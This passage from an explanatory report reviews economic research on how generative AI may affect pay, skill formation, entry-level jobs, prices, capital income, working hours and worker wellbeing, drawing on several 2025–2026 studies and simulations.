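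The model also implies changes in the value of college subjects. Mechanics, engineering, culinary arts, cosmetology, architecture, transportation and physics gain more than 1.5 percentage points relative to the average subject. Political science, religion, women's studies, sociology, philosophy and law lose the most because they depend heavily on verbal and social skills. These changes are modest next to a 28% rise in average pay, and the calculation doesn't allow for students switching subjects in response.

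### When adopting AI is expensive

All these figures assume that every worker uses AI and loses no output in adopting it. Althoff and Reichardt also ran a version in which employers decide worker by worker whether AI is worth adopting. In this version, training, time and reorganisation use up 28% of a worker's output for the slowest quarter of learners and 22% for the fastest.

If AI makes a worker 30% more productive but adopting it takes a quarter of her output, she produces 2.5% less than before. AI would have to raise her productivity by a third to break even. Many employers would not adopt it if it took this much output.

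The average pay gain then falls from 28% to 0.3%. The gap between high and low earners still narrows, by 15%. Since average pay hardly rises, some higher earners must earn less than they would have without AI.

The researchers inferred these costs from surveys in June, August and November 2024, by working out what costs would explain why less educated workers used AI less than others in the same occupation. The method counts every reason for not using AI as a cost, including an employer's ban. It also treats the cost as permanent, although people are still taking up AI. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which the share of US workers using language models rose from 30% in December 2024 to 38% a year later. The 0.3% is therefore probably too low for the long run, and the 28% would require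 every worker to use AI at no cost.

### Why another model finds wider pay gaps

Hosseini and Lichtinger also let AI lower the skill a job requires, but in their main model inequality between occupations rises by about 15%. Much of the disagreement seems to come from $\sigma$, which measures how strongly customers respond when an occupation's work gets cheaper. Hosseini and Lichtinger set it at 5, while Althoff and Reichardt use 1.57, the midpoint of two published estimates.

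A lower $\sigma$ shrinks the pay gain from higher productivity and makes newcomers reduce pay by more. In the pay equation from Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, the hypothetical vaccine designers' pay rises about 8% when $\sigma$ is 5, but falls about 1% when $\sigma$ is 1.57 and everything else is the same.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's condition for pay to rise more steeply with expertise holds only narrowly at a value of 5. At Althoff and Reichardt's value of 1.57, it fails by a wide margin, since the productivity term is about 0.02 and the term for newly qualified workers is 0.133. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model would probably give a much more equal result at this lower value.

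Both values of $\sigma$ may be reasonable, however. Hosseini and Lichtinger rated 923 detailed occupations, while Althoff and Reichardt use 93 broad groups. Customers can replace a paralegal's work with a legal secretary's more easily than a lawyer's with a builder's, so $\sigma$ should be higher for narrower occupations.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's 15% covers only gaps between occupations, while Althoff and Reichardt's 24% also reflects workers catching up with others in the same occupation.

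Both equalising effects depend on language models' guesses about how much easier AI makes each task. Althoff and Reichardt also had two experts rate some of an economist's tasks. The experts' ratings for work with AI, which were also guesses, had a correlation of 0.68 with the language models' ratings.

Job advertisements give better evidence. In occupations where the researchers expected one standard deviation more simplification, the use of specialised words in advertisements had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations relative to other occupations by early 2026. There was no such trend before 2022. However, employers can drop jargon from an advertisement without making the job easier, and Westby, Modestino and Cheng found that employers were asking for more experience in junior software jobs.

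### Whether people learn less with AI's help

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this by having 52 software developers complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. The developers had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

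Developers who had used AI scored 17% lower on the quiz, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, and were not significantly faster. The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How developers used AI | Average time | Average quiz score |
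|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it do the whole task | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 minutes | 24% |

Developers who asked the assistant for explanations learned far more and took little extra time. But only 26 people had the assistant, so each row covers just a few of them. They also chose how to use it, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway. Only four of the 52 participants had three years' coding experience or less, so the trial provides little evidence about people learning to program.

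Other experiments have found both gains and losses. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains. Trials with 1,222 people in total found an overall loss of about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

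The pattern is fairly consistent across the trials, although none of them assigned people either to ask AI for explanations or to hand it the task. Althoff and Reichardt's model leaves out this choice, since learning depends only on how hard the task is for the worker. If employers encouraged staff to ask for explanations, skills might fall less than the model predicts. Staff under pressure to work fast would probably hand over the task.

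### When the first jobs disappear

When employers give junior tasks to AI, novices can no longer learn by doing them. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model a career whose first half is junior work, the only route to the senior work of the second half, and machines take over some of the junior work. If AI is slightly cheaper than juniors, junior pay falls to match it, and senior pay rises by about as much because seniors now have cheaper help.

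The table applies their formulas to a hypothetical career in which juniors receive 40% of output and seniors 60%. The last column shows what the career is worth to someone starting it who values a dollar earned in the senior half at two thirds of a dollar earned now.

| Cost of AI | Junior pay | Senior pay | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | $40,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| 5% less than a junior | $38,000 | $62,100 | $79,400 |
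| Half as much as a junior | $20,000 | $95,200 | $83,500 |

If AI costs only slightly less than a junior, the career becomes less attractive because more of the pay comes later. Fewer people enter it, and a generation later there are fewer experienced workers. Long-run output falls because the people who stayed away would have produced more over their lives in that career than outside it. In this example, the career loses value unless AI costs at least 39% less than a junior.

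Workers who are already senior when AI arrives gain, because they get the higher senior pay without first having earned the lower junior pay. Any policy that prevented the fall in output would therefore leave some people worse off. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) also models skills that people acquire through their tasks. Asriyan and colleagues show, unlike this and similar work, that output can fall even when labour and financial markets work perfectly.

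Their evidence comes from robots rather than AI. In US industries where robots took over mostly junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce aged more, and pay rose more steeply with age. Azar and colleagues found that since ChatGPT's release, junior starting pay fell but senior starting pay did not significantly change, which only partly fits this account.

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, look at the same problem from the employer's side. Each year some juniors acquire the skills to become seniors, and some people at both levels leave. For the number of seniors to stay constant, promotions must replace departures, so

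$$\frac{\text{juniors}}{\text{seniors}} = \frac{d_h}{(1-d_l)\,q},$$

where $d_h$ and $d_l$ are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each year and $q$ is the chance that a junior qualifies. If 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave and 5% of juniors qualify, firms need 2.5 juniors for each senior. Productivity doesn't appear in the formula, so in the long run AI that only makes people faster leaves the ratio unchanged.

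The adjustment can still be harsh. Suppose a firm has 90 tasks, and its 10 seniors do four each while its 25 juniors do two each. If AI makes everyone 50% faster, the seniors can do 60 tasks and the firm needs only 10 juniors for the rest. As seniors leave, the firm hires juniors again and ends up with about 7 seniors and 17 juniors. Friebel and colleagues call people who look for a first job during the hiring slump a "lost cohort", while those who come later benefit from the shortage of seniors. If AI's effect is large enough, hiring can rise and fall several times before it settles.

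AI that helps juniors learn faster would permanently reduce the number of entry-level jobs for each senior one. If 10% of juniors qualified each year instead of 5%, the firm would need only 1.25 juniors per senior. Each junior would spend less time in an entry-level job, though, so having fewer of these jobs need not mean worse careers.

The model assumes that firms have a fixed amount of work and can dismiss people at no cost. The US payroll data show slower hiring rather than more dismissals, so the actual fall in junior jobs is probably more gradual than in the model. The data can't yet show whether the recent fall is temporary, as it is in the model, because the model's recovery depends on seniors leaving, which takes years.

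### Who could cope with losing a job

Althoff and Reichardt's model has no unemployment and assumes that every change of occupation costs the same, but in reality the cost varies a lot. Manning and Aguirre scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of US workers, on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The score combines workers' savings that they can spend quickly, how well their skills transfer to other occupations, how many jobs there are where they live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over.

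Earlier research links age, transferable skills and savings to the cost of losing a job. In one US study, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. In another, workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable lost 1% to 4% less in earnings. Savings mainly help people keep up their spending and search for longer, and the evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs is weak.

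Occupations more exposed to AI tend to have workers with higher scores for ability to cope, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average scores, such as managers and professionals. Another 6.1 million people, or 4.2% of workers, are in highly exposed occupations with scores in the bottom quarter. Most of them do clerical and administrative work, and they are especially common in college towns and state capitals in the Mountain West and Midwest.

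Professionals may be less safe than the index suggests. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Braga in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their pay, compared with 3% for high-school dropouts, though research on Sweden found that education reduced the loss. Savings can help a displaced lawyer pay her mortgage while she looks for work, but she may never earn as much again.

The index also provides little information about the young people who have fared worst in the employment data so far. It counts older workers as vulnerable, but its main version does not count workers under 25 as vulnerable. Because it scores people by occupation, it also leaves out those who never got a first job, for example as a bookkeeper.

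## What pay leaves out: prices, profits, workload and job quality

A worker whose pay falls can still end up better off if prices fall by a larger percentage. Suppose a bookkeeper on $50,000 a year takes a 2% cut, to $49,000, while the things she buys become 3% cheaper. Her $49,000 now buys what $50,515 used to, so she is about 1% better off. If prices had fallen by only 1%, she would be about 1% worse off.

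A worker gains from lower prices only on the things she buys herself. If she spends 10% of her budget on services that AI makes cheaper, such as translation, web design and legal advice, a 30% fall in their prices would cut her cost of living by 3%. The same fall would save 6% for a household that spends 20% of its budget on them.

Price changes from earlier digital technology helped richer households more. Arvai and Mann (2026), in *Consumption Inequality in the Digital Age*, found that high-income households spend a larger share of their budgets on digitally produced products, which have become relatively cheaper. In their model, these price changes add to the gains of high earners and reduce those of low earners. They studied digitalisation in general, but generative AI may follow the same pattern, since low earners rarely commission legal advice or web design. Most households' biggest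 bills are for housing, food, health care and education, and *A household expenditure approach to measuring AI progress* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts that AI will be slow to bring these down.

AI is also raising some prices. CNN (2026) reported in July that demand from data centres was pushing up the price of memory chips. The market researcher IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29%, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

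People also benefit directly from chatbots, often for free. Economists call the gap between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it consumer surplus. If someone would pay $30 a month for a chatbot that costs her nothing, her surplus is $30 a month, which GDP doesn't count. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that Americans' consumer surplus from these tools grew 58% in the year to July 2026. Richer people probably get more of it, because they use AI more. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites Census data in which 77% of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% in households earning under $25,000.

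### A 30% larger economy with 16% more consumption

A country's output can also grow much faster than its people's living standards. In *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Centre of Policy Studies paper G-367, Victoria University, Melbourne), Lennox and Dixon (2026) simulated the Australian economy after roughly two decades of adoption. In the simulation, GDP is 29.8% higher than without generative AI, but households' real consumption is only 16.2% higher.

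The model covers 45 industries and 97 occupations. Firms do each task in the cheapest of three ways: with a worker alone, with a worker who uses AI, or with equipment and AI. Workers end up using AI for 46.7% of the tasks that people used to do, and equipment and AI take over 9.1%.

Consumption grows less than GDP because the automated tasks need equipment, which firms must buy and keep replacing. Investment rises from 34.5% of GDP to 40.7%, and Australians have to save more to pay for it. Of every extra $30 of output, about $11 goes to consumption, $17 to investment and the rest to net exports.

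The number of jobs stays fixed in the model, so AI can only move them between occupations:

| Occupational group | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| Clerical and administrative workers | −187,000 |
| Professionals | −78,000 |
| Sales workers | −23,000 |
| Community and personal service workers | −4,000 |
| Managers | +42,000 |
| Labourers | +52,000 |
| Machinery operators and drivers | +75,000 |
| Technicians and trades workers | +124,000 |

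In this model, employment falls by up to 22% in some occupations and rises by up to 13% in others. Most manual occupations gain jobs, but delivery drivers lose some because their work is relatively easy to automate. Real pay rises in almost every occupation, though it rises least in clerical and administrative work and falls slightly for keyboard operators. So the losses are mainly job losses, and most people who keep an office job can buy more than before.

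The 29.8% rise in GDP depends heavily on how AI's abilities are spread across tasks. If more tasks see exceptionally large gains, GDP rises by up to 45.9%, and under less favourable assumptions it rises by 18.3%. The reference case also assumes that firms can use AI wherever it is cheapest, regardless of regulation or professional duties, and that no unemployment or new kinds of task arise.

### Who receives the income from capital

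Labour's share of Australian GDP falls from 60.0% to 52.4% in the simulation. If all prices moved together, total pay would rise by about 13% and income from capital by about 54%. Lennox and Dixon think this shift may matter more for inequality than the modest changes in pay between occupations.

However, the 54% overstates how much better off the owners of capital would be. Part of their income replaces worn-out equipment. The model also holds the rate of return fixed, so owners earn more only because they have saved more. That leaves out the extra profit of a company that uses AI to cut its costs but keeps its prices the same. In that case the bookkeeper could take the pay cut without getting the cheaper goods.

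Most workers own little of this capital. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, in which the wealthiest tenth of American households hold well over 80% of shares and mutual funds and the poorer half hold about 1%. A bookkeeper with a pension fund gets some of the gain, but probably much less than she would from a raise.

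In Australia, compulsory retirement saving gives employees a larger stake in profits. But Lennox and Dixon expect foreigners to fund much of the investment in AI and receive the returns on it. GDP includes those returns because they are produced in Australia, even though Australians can't spend them. The estimated 16.2% gain in consumption therefore depends on the assumption that Australians save enough to keep foreigners' net claims on the country constant relative to GDP.

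### Average gains and unequal pay in one formula

Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, explain how AI can raise average living standards while some occupations fall behind. They assume that AI makes "machines", including software, more productive in some occupations than in others. In the simplest version of their model, the pay of an exposed occupation relative to another changes by

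$$\ln\frac{\hat w_1}{\hat w_2} = \frac{m-e}{\kappa+m-1}\,\ln\frac{\hat P_1}{\hat P_2}.$$

Here $\hat w$ is new pay divided by old pay, and $\hat P$ is the new cost of the occupation's output divided by the old cost. The letter $m$ measures how easily machines replace workers, and $e$ is the price elasticity of demand. The letter $\kappa$ measures how easily workers change occupation. It is 1 if nobody can move and infinite if everyone can move freely.

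If $m$ is larger than $e$, employers replace workers faster than cheaper output brings in new customers, and relative pay falls. If $e$ is larger, relative pay rises. If the two are equal, everyone's real pay rises by the same percentage because goods have become cheaper.

Suppose AI lowers the cost of office work by 10% compared with building work, and builders' real pay rises by 4%. With $e$ at 1.34, the value Carpena and Galle use, the formula gives:

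| Situation in office work | $m$ | $\kappa$ | Pay relative to builders | Real pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers, who can move | 1.95 | 2.9 | −1.7% | +2.3% |
| AI replaces workers, who can't move | 1.95 | 1 | −3.2% | +0.6% |
| AI mostly helps workers, who can move | 0.9 | 2.9 | +1.7% | +5.7% |

When office workers can change occupations, some become builders, which holds down builders' pay and supports the pay of those who stay in office work. Carpena and Galle call these changes ripple effects. They estimate that older workers are less mobile than younger ones.

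In the full model, real pay rises in all nine broad groups of US occupations. The increase is 3.5% for scientific technicians and 3.6% in administrative services, but 4.8% for mechanics and transport workers. The share of people working as scientific technicians falls by 2.5%, while the share of mechanics and transport workers grows by almost 1.5%.

Carpena and Galle also estimate that total real income rises by 8.75% when people can change their hours and more of them find work. About half of that gain comes from higher hourly pay, roughly 30% from more people having jobs and 20% from longer hours, so people give up free time to earn some of the extra income. High-school dropouts gain most, at 9.3%, and people with postgraduate degrees gain least, at 8.6%.

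RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that the predictions rest on strong assumptions. The researchers took the size of AI's effect from the 2023 experiment with BCG consultants and scaled it by each occupation's exposure. Nobody has estimated $m$ for generative AI, so they picked a range from 0.9 to 3 and placed each occupation in it according to how people use Claude. They chose the range partly to match studies of payrolls and freelancing, so the model's similar prediction that manual workers fare better than clerical ones does not independently confirm those studies.

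### Who keeps the time AI saves

In Lennox and Dixon's simulation, firms change how they carry out tasks that make up about two thirds of current work, but far fewer people change occupation. A worker's day may therefore change a lot even if their pay and job title stay the same.

When AI saves workers an hour, they may finish earlier, work at an easier pace or do other work. Most of the Danish chatbot users Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. People often misjudge how much time AI saves them, though, as the METR trial showed.

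Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) measured time use directly in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Randomly chosen workers got an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of their other tasks, which suggests that workers kept some of the saved time for themselves. Several researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the assistant.

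Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied Americans' time diaries from 2004 to 2023 in *AI and the Extended Workday*. They found that as AI advanced, people in more exposed occupations worked longer hours and had less leisure, especially where workers had little bargaining power. The study compares occupations rather than randomly assigning people to use AI, so other changes in office work could explain part of the difference.

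Both results could be right. In the experiment, individuals got a new tool while their employers' expectations probably stayed the same. Once everyone has the tool, managers can raise targets, as they did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

Who benefits from the time AI saves probably depends as much on how employers assign and pay for work as on the technology. In customer support, where the next chat is already waiting, the agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study finished chats sooner and handled more of them at once, so most of the saved time went to the employer. A freelance designer who charges $200 for a logo and finishes it in half the time keeps the whole saving until clients start to expect a lower price. Salaried professionals who plan their own day keep some of it. Nobody seems to have measured this split across many occupations.

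### Satisfaction, motivation and staff turnover

AI can make work more pleasant or duller, depending on whether it takes over the tedious tasks or the interesting ones. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, people who had ChatGPT reported higher job satisfaction, but they had used it for only one short task.

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did better work with AI, but when they moved on to a task without it, they felt more in control but were less motivated and more bored than before. If jobs mix tasks done with and without AI, the tasks left to people may become less satisfying. The experiments were short, so they don't show whether people get used to the change.

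Surveys of people in ordinary jobs give mixed results. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* reports on a 2026 survey of employed Americans. About 48% of them used AI for none of the work tasks listed. Those who used it for more tasks were slightly more satisfied with their lives, by 0.10 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use. On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, that would be a fifth of a point. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for occupation and remote work, but people who are more satisfied may be more willing to try AI.

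*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, found a weak link in the other direction. People more exposed to AI at work reported lower life satisfaction and less financial security. But this study also counted software that allocates work and tracks staff. That software takes decisions away from workers, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter usually decides what to do with the draft. The two surveys' results may differ partly because they cover different kinds of AI.

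Staff turnover is easier to measure than satisfaction. An early version of Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study found that fewer customer support agents left once they had the AI assistant, and that customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. These findings are better evidence of improved working conditions than a fall in resignations across the economy. The drop in job moves that Azar and colleagues found in highly exposed work could mean that unhappy workers had fewer offers elsewhere.

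The best evidence on longer-term wellbeing predates generative AI. Giuntella, König and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, used a German survey that repeatedly interviewed the same people between 2000 and 2020. They compared workers whose first occupation was exposed to AI with other workers and found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health. Health improved slightly among exposed workers, especially those without a degree, possibly because their jobs became less physically demanding.

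When the researchers used workers' own reports of how much AI they encountered, they found small negative effects on life and job satisfaction. The AI of those years included factory systems that could spare people heavy work. A chatbot can't do that for an office clerk, so the German health gains may not carry over to the occupations most exposed now.
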